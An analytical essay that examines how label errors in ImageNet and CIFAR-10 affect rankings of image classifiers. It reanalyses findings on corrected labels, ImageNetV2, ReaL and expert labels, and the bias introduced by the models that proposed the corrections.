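The formula can settle this. The paper does not list accuracies on the benign set, but they can be estimated from the whole-set figures that cgnorthcutt published. PyTorch's ResNet-50 matched the original label on 37,530 of the 50,000 images, 193 of them in the correctable set. ResNet-18 matched it on 34,185, 93 of them in the correctable set. Outside the correctable set, ResNet-50 therefore matched the original label on 3,245 more images than ResNet-18.

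Some of these 3,245 images are in the unknown-label set. If the two models did equally well on that set, all of ResNet-50's lead comes from benign images, and d_B is 3,245 / 47,084, or 6.9 points. If the gap between them on that set was the same as on the correctable set's original labels, d_B is 6.7 points. Since d_C is 8.7 points, the crossing is at 43% or 44%, far above 9%.

The same calculation for other models gives the following estimates.

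| Larger model | Its lead on benign images | ResNet-18's lead on correctable images | ResNet-18 wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 1.6 to 1.9 points | 15.6 points | 9% to 11% |
| DenseNet-169 (Keras) | 5.4 to 5.7 points | 11.6 points | 32% to 33% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.7 to 6.9 points | 8.7 points | 43% to 44% |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 12.4 to 12.8 points | 16.1 points | 44% |

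Northcutt and colleagues mark crossings at 9%, 31% and 43% in their graph, close to these estimates. The 9% result therefore almost certainly refers to the Keras checkpoint. Even if PyTorch's ResNet-50 had matched the original label on all 1,488 unknown-label images and ResNet-18 on none, the crossing would still be at 30%, well above 9%.

The Keras checkpoint is unusually weak for a ResNet-50. cgnorthcutt notes that ResNets perform better in PyTorch, and that Keras models were usually less accurate than their published scores. PyTorch's checkpoint may be almost a point more accurate than assumed here, since a user on PyTorch's forum measured it at 76.02% (*Unable to reproduce accuracies on ImageNet validation set*). With that figure, the crossing would be at about 47%.

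The headline result is thus correct for one pair of checkpoints but misleading about the two architectures. For ResNet-18 to overtake the better ResNet-50, noise prevalence would have to rise by about 40 points, not six. The two ResNet-50 checkpoints have the same number of layers and parameters, so capacity cannot explain the difference between them.

### How noisy real test sets are

Northcutt and colleagues correctly argue that their estimate of 2.9% is too low, because nobody had checked the images the program did not flag. When they and the experienced labeler reviewed 1,000 unflagged images, one from each class, they found problems with the labels of 160. They concluded that closer to 20% of the validation set has a label error, not 6%.

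Only 32 of these 160 errors are correctable and count toward noise prevalence, however, because both labels fit in 91 cases and neither fit in 37. If 3.2% of all unflagged images are correctable, ImageNet has about 1,400 more correctable images and a noise prevalence of roughly 6%, about twice the original estimate. That is still too low for ResNet-18 to overtake even the weak ResNet-50, if the models behave on these images as they do on the known ones.

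The other datasets in the paper are not noisy enough either. The researchers examined ten test sets of images, text and audio. The highest estimated error rate was 10.1%, for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles by players of an online game. Many of QuickDraw's errors have no agreed correction. The workers' votes on a sample imply a noise prevalence of about 6%, although this too leaves out errors that the program missed.

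The researchers chose these datasets because they are widely used, and a company's own data may have many more wrong labels. But the simulation is a poor guide to very noisy data, because it changes only the test set, and the models had trained on ImageNet's fairly clean labels. If 40% of a dataset's labels were wrong, many of the training labels would presumably be wrong too, and training on them would change what both the small and the large model learn. The simulation also assumes that the additional wrong labels would resemble the 1,428 the researchers found.

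Their advice to correct the test labels before choosing a model does not depend on any of this, since corrected labels let people measure which model is better on their own data. They also suggest keeping a set of corrected images secret to check whether new models have fitted a benchmark's errors. The advice to prefer smaller models for noisy data has much weaker support. A smaller model does better overall only if its advantage on the mislabeled images outweighs its disadvantage on all the others. For the best networks in the study, more than 40% of the labels must be wrong and correctable for that to happen.

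### The repeat on CIFAR-10

The researchers repeated the experiment with 13 models on CIFAR-10 and reported the same trend. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as "cat", "frog" and "truck". In their main example, the 11-layer network VGG-11 did better on the corrected labels than VGG-19, a similar but deeper network. According to the paper, VGG-11 would also score higher overall if the share of originally mislabeled images in the test set rose by just five percentage points.

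This result rests on very few images. The program flagged 275, the workers judged 54 to be errors and only 18 were correctable. VGG-11 gave the corrected label for 12 of the 18 and VGG-19 for seven, a difference of five images. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if VGG-11 was right on every image that VGG-19 got right, and on five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, there would be a one in 16 chance that the same model was right on all five images where they differed.

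The simulation is also more extreme for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet. CIFAR-10's noise prevalence is only 0.2%, and the first crossing in the researchers' graph is at 6%. To reach that level, they had to remove about 97% of the benign images, which left a test set of about 300 images.

The other models' results do not follow size closely. ResNet-18 gave the corrected label for ten of the 18 images and ResNet-50 for eight, which fits the pattern, but MobileNet-v2, a compact network designed for phones, came last with five. The CIFAR-10 results are compatible with the ImageNet finding, but 18 images are too few to add much support.

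## The case that most of the recorded progress was real

The newer models' lead narrowed under the ReaL labels, and some comparisons reversed on the correctable images, but the overall ranking changed little in either case. The opposing view is that newer models scored higher mainly because they recognized objects better. The best evidence for this view comes from labels that experts checked answer by answer, though the first test of it used new photographs.

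### New photographs, labeled the old way

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, asked whether years of testing on the same 50,000 validation images had produced models tuned to those images. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's makers had also used, with a similar range of upload dates. As before, Mechanical Turk workers looked at a grid of pictures and picked the pictures that fit a given class.

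At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, and models classify pictures with a high selection frequency more accurately. To make the new test as hard as the old one, the researchers mixed original validation images into the grids and estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each class. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution, looked through all 10,000 and removed incorrect ones.

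Every model did worse on the new images, by 11.8 percentage points on average, but the order of the models barely changed.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy, original images | Top-1 accuracy, new images | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 → 30 |
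| VGG-19 (with batch normalization) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

NASNet-large, which ranked 29th of 34 on Northcutt and colleagues' corrected images, ranked first here. Across all the models, a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × (original accuracy) − 20.2 points.

A ten-point lead on the old images thus became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. Tuning should have shrunk the lead and produced a slope below 1. Researchers designed later models after more rounds of trial and error on the old validation images, so tuning should have inflated those models' scores most. The same study also included 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, where the slope was even steeper, at 1.69.

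Recht and colleagues point out that their test would not detect tuning that raised every model's score by the same amount, because every score would then fall equally on new images and the slope would not change. The published accuracies would be too high, but the differences between models would still be real.

### Why accuracy fell by 12 points

Most of the drop appears to be an artifact of how the researchers matched the images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, use an analogy in which one pile of coins always lands heads and another pile is fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads each time, because they "match" the rigged ones. On the next ten flips, the chosen fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

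Selection frequencies based on ten workers are similarly noisy. A picture that 60% of all workers would select may happen to get eight votes out of ten. Such overestimates are more common among search results from Flickr, many of which fit the class badly, than among ImageNet's images, which had already passed a vote. So when the researchers paired new and old images with the same measured frequency, the new ones tended to have a lower true frequency.

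In a simplified model of this process, if n workers judge each picture, the finished test set behaves like a mixture:

share of images that resemble the unfiltered search results = k / (n + k),

where k depends on how selection frequencies vary among the search results. With k = 4, a value that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, and ten workers, the share is 29%. It shrinks as more workers vote but never reaches zero.

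They tested the explanation by having 40 workers judge each image. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. With 40 workers, the averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were harder. In Recht and colleagues' data, matching the images on five votes instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

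Reweighting the new images to match the old ones on the 40-worker votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those votes are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that allows for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. If this estimate is right, tuning that helped all models equally can't have raised their scores by much more than 3.6 points.

The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. So better models still keep their lead on new images, but there is no longer good evidence that the lead grows. Within the margin of error, it could also shrink by up to 8%.

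### What new photographs cannot rule out

These results are strong evidence that newer models did not gain their lead by tuning to the original 50,000 images. They provide little evidence about whether the models learned labeling habits, because ImageNetV2's labels were collected in the same way as the original ones, so learning those habits would raise accuracy about as much on both test sets. The slope should therefore be near 1 whether newer models are better at recognizing objects or better at guessing labels.

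Recht and colleagues removed some wrong labels when they checked ImageNetV2 by hand, but each image still had only one label. Volkov and colleagues judge that ImageNet's structural problems carry over to ImageNetV2 at a similar rate. Vasudevan and colleagues found a similar pattern with ViT-3B, the model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy. They sampled 100 of its apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that the model was right or the label was at fault in 47 of them, compared with 44% in their earlier review of the original images.

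### Experts check the models' answers

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, relabeled original and new images. They collected the top predictions of 72 models, published between 2012 and 2018, on 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images gathered for ImageNetV2, which gave 182,597 different answers. Three of the researchers studied how the classes differ, then judged each answer right or wrong over three months. An image could have any number of right answers, and the reviewers accepted synonyms and broader classes, such as "tusker" for an African elephant with tusks. They found more than one right answer for 18.2% of the validation images.

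Accuracy against these labels had an almost perfectly linear relationship with top-1 accuracy, with few changes in rank. The median model scored 8.9 points higher on these labels than on the original ones. A strong correlation does not by itself show that the gaps between models stay the same size, but the researchers also give scores for individual models on 1,000 images from each test set. The next table compares two of these models, with top-1 and ReaL accuracies from *Are we done with ImageNet?*. FixResNeXt-101 is a much larger network than ResNet-50 and was first trained on a billion Instagram images.

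| Measure | ResNet-50 | FixResNeXt-101 | Lead in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy, original images | 76.1% | 86.4% | 10.3 | 43% |
| ReaL accuracy, original images | 82.9% | 89.7% | 6.8 | 40% |
| Expert labels, original images | 84.2% | 95.5% | 11.3 | 72% |
| Expert labels, ImageNetV2 | 75.7% | 89.6% | 13.9 | 57% |

FixResNeXt-101's lead does not shrink on the experts' labels. The same is true on new photographs, where the model could not benefit from tuning to the old images or guessing between valid labels. The 11.3-point lead was measured on only 1,000 images, so it has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. That is too imprecise to show that the lead grew, but a fall to the 6.8 points measured with ReaL labels is unlikely.

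This suggests that some of the narrowing on ReaL came from the ReaL labels. FixResNeXt-101 scores 5.8 points lower on them than on the experts' labels, while ResNet-50 scores only 1.3 points lower. Crowd workers who could not tell similar species apart might produce this pattern. They would reject some right answers, which lowers the stronger model's score slightly more, and accept some wrong ones, which raises the weaker model's score more because it gives more wrong answers.

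A larger comparison gives a similar result. Vasudevan and colleagues updated the expert labels for the 20,000 validation images and scored ResNet-50 and ViT-3B on them. ViT-3B led by 13.5 points in top-1 accuracy (89.5% against 76.0%) and by 13.0 points on the expert labels (97.8% against 84.8%). The updated labels favor ViT-3B somewhat, because the reviewers had looked for faulty labels among its apparent mistakes. But even at its score before that review, 96.3%, ViT-3B leads by 11.5 points and makes about a quarter as many errors as ResNet-50.

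A stronger model can have learned some habits even if its lead is equal on both kinds of label. Suppose that 20% of the images show two objects and the rest show one, and that a new model recognizes objects correctly on ten percent more of the images in each group. Its accuracy against complete labels rises by ten points. If it picks between two visible objects at random, its top-1 accuracy rises by only nine points, because half of its extra correct answers on the two-object images don't match the original label. If top-1 accuracy also rises by ten points, the extra point must come from choosing the same object as the original label more often, either out of habit or because that object is more prominent. The expert labels are therefore consistent with some learned habits, but not with habits accounting for most of the newer models' lead.

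### What people see as the main object

Tsipras and colleagues counted how often a model named the object that their annotators chose as the main one. A model that learns to answer "pickelhaube" where people would say "military uniform" gains top-1 accuracy but scores lower on this measure.

Models with higher top-1 accuracy also named the main object more often. Additional matches with the original labels explain only part of this improvement, so the models also named the main object more often when their answers missed the original label.

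Weak and strong models also lost about the same amount of top-1 accuracy, roughly ten points, on images with several objects. If newer models had become much better at guessing which object the original label named, this penalty should have become clearly smaller. They may still have improved modestly. As models recognize more objects, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from naming a valid object other than the labeled one, which would have made the penalty grow if their guessing had not improved.

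Newer models also had not found hidden cues that predict every arbitrary label. Even the best models had less than 40% top-1 accuracy on some confusing pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle".

### Points or errors?

The ReaL labels are the strongest evidence against this view because they reduce the newer models' lead the most. The reduction looks larger or smaller depending on the unit. *Are we done with ImageNet?* lists scores on both the original and ReaL labels for 30 models, and three comparisons show how the choice of unit matters.

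| Comparison | Top-1 gain | ReaL gain | Reduction in top-1 errors | Reduction in ReaL errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 19.7 points | 20.1 points | 45% | 54% |
| ResNet-50 → Noisy Student | 12.3 points | 7.6 points | 51% | 45% |
| BiT-L → Noisy Student | 0.83 points | 0.01 points | 7% | 0.1% |

Noisy Student makes 51% fewer errors than ResNet-50 on the original labels and 45% fewer on the ReaL labels. The difference looks much larger in accuracy points, where the ReaL gain is only 62% of the top-1 gain. That ratio exaggerates how much of the progress was false, because ResNet-50 already has 82.9% ReaL accuracy and so has fewer points left to gain.

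Counting errors does not always favor the newer models. PNASNet-large's accuracy was 26.4 percentage points higher than AlexNet's on the original images and 28.2 points higher on the harder images collected by Recht and colleagues. But it made 61% fewer errors than AlexNet on the original images and only 50% fewer on the new ones. Progress can therefore look larger on either the hard test or the easy one, depending on whether it is measured in points or as a percentage reduction in errors.

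Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that can be used to compare tests of different difficulty. Each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and a model gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), then

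accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

A model with more skill scores higher on every test set, so the order of the models never changes. Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy gives a score that rises linearly with skill. The researchers offer this as an illustration of how such regular results could arise and do not claim it is the true explanation.

On this scale, Noisy Student's gain over ResNet-50 is 25% smaller with the ReaL labels than with the original ones, compared with 38% smaller in points and 13% smaller in the share of errors removed. But the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 is 13% larger with the ReaL labels. If the two sets of labels differed only in difficulty, the ratio of the ReaL gain to the original gain would be the same for early and late models. The table therefore supports the ReaL study's finding that the link between the two scores weakened, whichever unit one uses.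 But results with the expert labels suggest that faults in the ReaL labels caused much of the weakening.

A weaker link is also compatible with a stable ranking. A slope of 0.51, which the ReaL study found for its stronger models, halves a lead without reversing it. The 30 models form 435 pairs, and only two pairs change order:

- Assemble-ResNet-50 leads a version of ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images by 0.11 points on the original labels, but trails it by 0.37 on ReaL.
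- SimCLR leads ResNet-50 by 0.46 points on the original labels, but trails it by 0.12 on ReaL.

One other pair, BiT-M and a larger ResNeXt-101, ties at 85.40% on the original labels. Every lead of half a point or more on the original labels remains on ReaL, though it is sometimes tiny.

### Milder mistakes

Guessing better between valid labels does not remove real mistakes, so the kinds of mistakes that remain are useful evidence even where the size of the models' lead is disputed.

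Vasudevan and colleagues sorted ViT-3B's 378 confirmed mistakes into four types. In 64% of cases, the model had confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% involved something that has no ImageNet class but resembles something that does, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster. In another 14%, the model had apparently relied on the surroundings. For example, it labeled an image "desktop computer" when the image showed a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The remaining 8% involved unusual examples of their class.

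The program that Peychev and colleagues ran on 962 models uses the same four types. It first accepts answers that name another visible object or an overlapping class. These account for many supposed errors, and missing labels alone explain up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. The program then checks whether each remaining answer belongs to the same group of similar classes as a correct label, using 161 groups that the researchers drew up by hand. It checks for the other three types before it counts an error as a severe failure.

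Severe failures fell faster than errors as a whole. Better guessing of the original label can't explain this, because the program had already excluded disagreements in which both labels were valid. Confusions between similar classes made up to 88% of the remaining errors on animals and other organisms, and up to 50% on man-made objects. At the same accuracy, models trained on more images made fewer severe failures, while the number of parameters made little difference.

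The program is a reasonable but inexact substitute for expert review. Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, it classed 62 as severe failures although the experts had found an explanation for them. It assigned the same explanation as the experts to 73% of the others. When several explanations fit, it always assigns the mildest, so its count of severe failures depends partly on how broadly the researchers defined their groups.

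One of its results, for man-made objects, is less reassuring. Mistakes caused by relying on the surroundings made up a growing share of errors as accuracy rose, reaching 15% in the best models. Learned associations between objects were therefore among the harder faults to remove. The growing share does not mean that the best models relied on surroundings more than others, because the total number of errors was falling.

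Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that stronger models eliminate the most obvious mistakes first. The experts also reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups, which has 90.9% top-1 accuracy. They classed 35.7% of its mistakes as major, compared with 40.7% for ViT-3B, a difference small enough to be chance. Greedy Soups made far fewer major mistakes, about 89 against 155, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes of every kind.

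They also collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. Most models from AlexNet to the ResNets get between 10 and 25 of these right. Several of the most accurate models do better, and a version of CoCa with 91.0% top-1 accuracy gets 42 right. The older models' scores are hard to interpret, because the images were chosen from those that strong models get wrong, and weak models fail on different images. But CoCa's result suggests that some gains above 90% top-1 accuracy reflect better recognition of objects that people find easy to name.

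### Leads of a point or less

The case for real progress is much weaker for small differences between the best models. Noisy Student leads BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels, which is about 415 images, but by only 0.01 points in ReaL accuracy, or about five images. Noisy Student may be better at recognizing objects in ways that the ReaL labels don't capture, or its whole lead may come from fitting quirks of the original labels. The two scores aren't enough to tell which. A difference of a point or less at the top of a leaderboard may therefore reflect only how well the models fit those quirks.

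Shankar and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy predicted accuracy on their own labels very well for the models they tested. They warned that this might not last, and recommended that researchers also report accuracy measured against several valid labels per image.

However, those labels will hide real progress unless experts keep updating them. Greedy Soups leads ViT-3B by 1.4 points on the original labels. On the labels that the experts had updated after reviewing ViT-3B, its lead was at first only 0.2 points (98.1% against 97.9%). But 198 of the Greedy Soups answers marked wrong had not been reviewed. The experts found that 82 of them were correct and another ten involved a problem with the image or its label. This raised the accuracy of Greedy Soups to 98.6%, with 249 mistakes left against ViT-3B's 378.

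## Whether the corrected labels favor some models by the way they were made

Greedy Soups gained half a point after experts looked at its answers, so a model's score on corrected labels depends partly on which models' answers people checked. This concern is more serious for the study in which ResNet-18 overtook larger networks, because a single model both picked out the suspicious images and proposed their corrections. ResNet-18 may have come first because larger models had learned the wrong labels, or because its answers resembled those of the model that proposed the corrections.

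### How the picking can decide the winner

Suppose 100 images in a test set have wrong labels. Model F predicts the right class for 60 of them and the same wrong class as the label for the other 40. To find errors, researchers flag each image where F's prediction differs from the label and ask people whether the prediction is better. People confirm all 60 corrections. The other 40 errors go unnoticed because F's predictions match those labels.

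F scores 100% on the 60 corrected images because its own answers became the labels. Three other models, G, H and K, are tested on the same images, and whenever one of them misses the right label, it gives the original wrong label. G is as accurate as F, but its mistakes are unrelated to F's. H is also as accurate as F and resembles it, so 50 of the 60 images H gets right are among the 60 F gets right. K is more accurate than the others, and its mistakes are unrelated to F's.

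| Model | Right on all 100 errors | Right on the 60 that F flagged | Right on the 40 that F missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, which did the flagging | 60 | 60 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| H, similar to F | 60 | 50 (83%) | 10 (25%) |
| G, unrelated to F | 60 | 36 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| K, unrelated to F and better | 70 | 42 (70%) | 28 (70%) |

K is the best model on the full set of 100 errors but comes third on the corrected images. On the corrected images, G appears to repeat 40% of the wrong labels and F none, although each repeats 40 of the full 100. Every correction is right, and the distortion comes entirely from leaving out the images on which F failed.

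The effect of this kind of picking on a model depends on how much the model's answers overlap with F's, and how often it agrees with the original label where F does not. Being large or accurate does not by itself put a model at a disadvantage. K still beats G because neither resembles F.

### The missing ResNet-50

Northcutt and colleagues report that they used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet images and proposed the class to which it gave the highest probability. They flagged the 10.9% of images with the lowest margins. Any model with less than 89% top-1 accuracy disagrees with the original label on more images than that, so its first guess on every flagged image must have been another class. The flagging model should therefore match none of the original labels on the correctable set and all 1,428 of the corrected ones.

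None of the 34 models in the comparison comes close to this. The percentages in the paper convert into the following numbers of images.

| Model | Gave the corrected label | Gave the original label | Gave a third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagging model, by construction | 1,428 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 1,177 | 93 | 158 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 1,053 | 193 | 182 |
| ResNet-34 (PyTorch) | 1,037 | 189 | 202 |
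| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 1,006 | 218 | 204 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 954 | 212 | 262 |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 947 | 280 | 201 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 842 | 158 | 428 |

PyTorch's ResNet-50 ranks second, but its first guess differs from the proposed label on 375 images, and the Keras version's differs on 474. So neither model can have done the flagging in the form the researchers later scored.

The fine-tuning on parts of the test set may explain the mismatch, because a fine-tuned ResNet-50 would make somewhat different predictions from the published checkpoint. Cleanlab, a company with which Northcutt and Athalye were affiliated, briefly describes the released probabilities in *Cross Validated Predicted Probabilties for each of the ten datasets*. Neither this description nor the paper identifies the ImageNet checkpoint, so it is unclear which network's predictions were used to propose the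 corrections.

Fine-tuning does not readily explain why ResNet-18 did so well. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 should still resemble the ResNet-50 it started from more than it resembles ResNet-18. Yet of all 34 models, ResNet-18 predicted the corrected label most often, the original label least often, and a class other than these two least often. That last result is odd for a network with 68.37% top-1 accuracy, because weak models usually predict unrelated classes more often than strong ones, as AlexNet does here.

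The flagging model may have been a ResNet-18 or something close to it, despite what the paper states, which would explain the whole pattern. However, the researchers write that they tried several common models for each dataset and used the most accurate one, which should have been the larger network. The ResNet-18 in the table also matches 93 original labels, so only a fine-tuned or otherwise different version of it could have done the flagging.

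ResNet-18 might instead be more resistant to wrong labels because it is small. In that case, ResNet-34 should share much of the advantage, since it has the same design with only 16 more layers. But on the corrected labels, ResNet-34 scores 9.8 points below ResNet-18 and only 2.2 points above ResNet-152. If size were the cause, most of its effect would have to occur between 18 and 34 layers.

The files needed to settle this are public. Cleanlab released the flagging model's probabilities for all the validation images, and Northcutt's GitHub repository *benchmarking-keras-pytorch* contains the outputs of the Keras and PyTorch checkpoints. Fine-tuning would prevent an exact match, but comparing the models' top predictions would show which checkpoint the flagging model most resembled.

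### Other signs of resemblance

The rest of the ranking also suggests that resemblance mattered. The 12 models with the highest accuracy on the corrected labels all come from PyTorch, although 13 of the 34 come from Keras. The PyTorch version does better for six of the seven architectures that appear in both libraries. VGG-16, for example, scores 71.43% in PyTorch and 66.11% in Keras.

This would be expected if the flagging model was a PyTorch checkpoint, because models that share a training recipe and image preprocessing probably make similar mistakes. Some of the difference may arise only because the Keras checkpoints are generally weaker. Either way, comparing ResNet-18 with NASNet-large also compares two libraries.

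Resemblance and size do not explain the bottom of the ranking. AlexNet, which has only eight layers, comes last, just below the two SqueezeNets, which have very few parameters. All three do badly on the corrected labels because they often predict a class that is neither the original label nor the corrected one. A model therefore also needs a certain level of skill to do well on these images.

NASNet-large, ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 choose a third class for almost the same number of images, between 201 and 204. They differ in how they divide the remaining images between the original and the corrected label. NASNet-large gives the original label 91 times more often than ResNet-34 does. It may have learned more of the wrong labels, or it may share fewer answers with the flagging model, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

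The correctable set also includes only images on which agreeing with the original label was a mistake. Workers kept the label on 2,524 flagged images and replaced it on 1,428, so a model that always predicted the original label would have been right on 64% of these images.

### What the human checks can fix

The program only nominated images, and people confirmed every correction, so ResNet-18 can't have scored well by sharing another model's errors. But the example with model F shows that the ranking can be misleading even when every correction is right, because the images may not be a fair sample.

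The experts' review of 934 flagged images broadly supports the workers' judgments. The experts found errors in 41.4% of the labels, almost the same as the workers' 42.2%. They spent 67 seconds per image on average, compared with the workers' five. At least two experts looked at each image, and they agreed on 77% of the images and settled the others together.

The two groups differed on what kind of error they saw. The experts called fewer images correctable (165 against 205, as noted earlier) and more often decided that neither label fit (10.6% against 6.4%). Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known a better answer than either label. If so, a model that gave that better answer would be marked wrong under both the original and the corrected label, so some of NASNet-large's 201 third-class answers may be right.

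The negative correlation between accuracy on the original labels and accuracy on the corrected labels also held when four or all five of the workers had to agree on a correction, so careless votes are unlikely to have produced it. But all three versions of the correctable set come from the same 5,440 flagged images and use the same proposed labels. A stricter vote removes doubtful corrections but doesn't add any of the label errors that the flagging model missed.

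The repeat on CIFAR-10 has the same problem. The researchers flagged images with a VGG network but do not give its depth, so VGG-11's lead over VGG-19 could depend on which of the two was closer to the flagging model.

### The errors that the program missed

The best evidence about the missing images is the experts' review of 1,000 unflagged ones, of which 16% had label problems. Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a problem, but the program flagged so few that most of the faulty labels, an estimated 20% of all labels, were on unflagged images.

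By the review's estimate, about 1,400 more images are correctable, give or take roughly 500, so the 1,428 known ones are only about half of the total. By the experts' stricter standard, fewer than 1,000 of the flagged images are correctable, and the program missed more correctable images than it found. These estimates are rough because the experts looked at one image per class, regardless of how many the program had flagged in that class.

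Northcutt and colleagues argue that the label errors they missed make their analysis too favorable to high-capacity models, since more correctable images would mean a higher noise prevalence. This holds only if smaller models keep their advantage on the missed images, and there is reason to doubt that they do. The program missed an image when the flagging model predicted its wrong label or only weakly predicted a different one. That model and similar ones probably did worst on these images.

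If ResNet-18 and NASNet-large did equally well on the missed half, ResNet-18's lead on all correctable images would fall from 16 points to about eight. By the crossing-point formula, more than 60% of a test set, rather than 44%, would then have to be correctable for ResNet-18 to do better overall. If NASNet-large did better on the missed half, the lead would be smaller still. Nobody has scored the models on a large sample of missed images, so the true figure is unknown.

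The missed images also matter because they probably reflect many of the most consistent labeling quirks. Confident learning is best at finding labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. A model trained on labels that call domestic ferrets "black-footed ferret" will tend to predict that label too, leaving the picture unflagged. Fine-tuning on the validation set would strengthen this tendency.

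The workers' interface may have hidden such habits too. In an earlier version of the paper, Northcutt and colleagues explain that they took the example pictures for each class from the training set, choosing ones on which the model was confident. If most training pictures of a class show the wrong animal, the examples probably do too, and workers would confirm the wrong label. The correctable set may therefore understate how much both large and small models have learned from the labelers.

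### The models behind the ReaL labels

The ReaL study is open to a milder form of the same objection, because the six models that proposed its labels were also among those it scored. They were BiT-L, VGG-16, BiT-M (a version of BiT-L trained on less data), Inception v3, a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images, and CPC v2, which trains on unlabeled images before labeled ones.

Raters could approve any first guess by these six models, except where all six agreed with the original label. A valid answer from another model counted as an error if it was not on the list of candidates. The lists' estimated recall of 97.1% suggests that such cases were rare. But the true recall may be lower, because the experts also worked from suggestions by the full group of 19 models, and a valid label that none of the 19 had suggested would not have counted as missing.

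BiT-M, which proposed labels, and a larger ResNeXt-101, which did not, both have 85.40% top-1 accuracy on the original labels. If proposing labels brought a large advantage, BiT-M should do better on ReaL, but *Are we done with ImageNet?* lists a slightly lower score for it, 89.02% against 89.11%. This is only a rough test, because a smaller version of the same ResNeXt was one of the six proposers and may have proposed many of the labels that the larger one predicts.

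A small advantage could still help explain why Noisy Student's 0.83-point lead over BiT-L disappears on ReaL. The raters always saw BiT-L's answers, but Noisy Student was not among the 19 candidate models. The raters' list would need to omit a valid Noisy Student answer on fewer than one image in 100 to hide a real lead of this size. Greedy Soups gained half a point when experts reviewed its answers, which suggests that such an effect is plausible.

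But this cannot explain the larger changes. Noisy Student's lead over ResNet-50 shrank by 4.7 points under the ReaL labels, and neither model proposed any of those labels. Four of the six proposers are in the stronger half of the models, so an advantage for proposers would have helped the stronger models as a group and is unlikely to explain their slow gains on ReaL.

All six proposers score 100% by definition on the 25,111 images that nobody re-rated, while a later model that correctly rejects one of those labels is marked wrong. As with the missed errors in the 2021 study, the mistakes that many models share are the most likely to remain in the labels.

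### Suggestions to the annotators of 2026

The group at the Czech Technical University had people relabel all the images instead of only a selection. The first version of the new labels, called ReGT, is from March 2026 and covers 625 classes. The second, from August, covers all 1,000. Annotators could assign any class and as many labels as an image needed, so no single model decided which images to correct or which correction to offer.

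The annotators did see suggestions, however. Volkov and colleagues describe a tool that displayed OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes for each image, with example pictures. It also showed up to five boxes from OWLv2, a program that locates objects, which annotators could accept, change or ignore. Suggestions can remind annotators of classes they have forgotten, such as "space bar". In the March paper, Kisel and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may introduce bias, but credit them with preventing many of the omissions found in the original labels.

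A list of 20 classes is much less restrictive than a single proposal, and it probably includes the answers of most good models. The list may affect labels mainly when two similar classes seem to fit an image and only one is listed, because an annotator will tend to pick that one. This would help OpenCLIP and other models trained to match images with text, such as SigLIP.

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, gained the most accuracy from the March labels. The suggestions shown to annotators are unlikely to be the main reason, because they came from OpenCLIP rather than the language models. But some of these models contain an image-reading component trained much like OpenCLIP, so they may have benefited indirectly.

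### GPT-4o's answers in a second pass

The March study also tested what happens when annotators see a language model's answers. Kisel and colleagues took images on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had disagreed with the new labels and sent them back to annotators. Each image came with four anonymous answers: GPT-4o's, SigLIP 2's, the original ImageNet label and the group's first re-annotation. For about half of the disputed images with a single label, the annotators replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer alongside it.

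The researchers conclude that many errors survived their first careful pass and that GPT-4o helped people find them. If so, the first version of the labels was unfair to GPT-4o, and the second pass partly corrected this. The annotators rejected about half of GPT-4o's answers, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. The answers were also anonymous, so the annotators could not defer to GPT-4o's reputation.

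The other reading is that people accept a plausible label more readily when it is suggested to them, as the original labelers probably did. Keeping the label's source anonymous does not prevent this. Showing annotators a model's answers in a second pass may therefore shift the labels toward those answers, even when they are no better than the existing labels.

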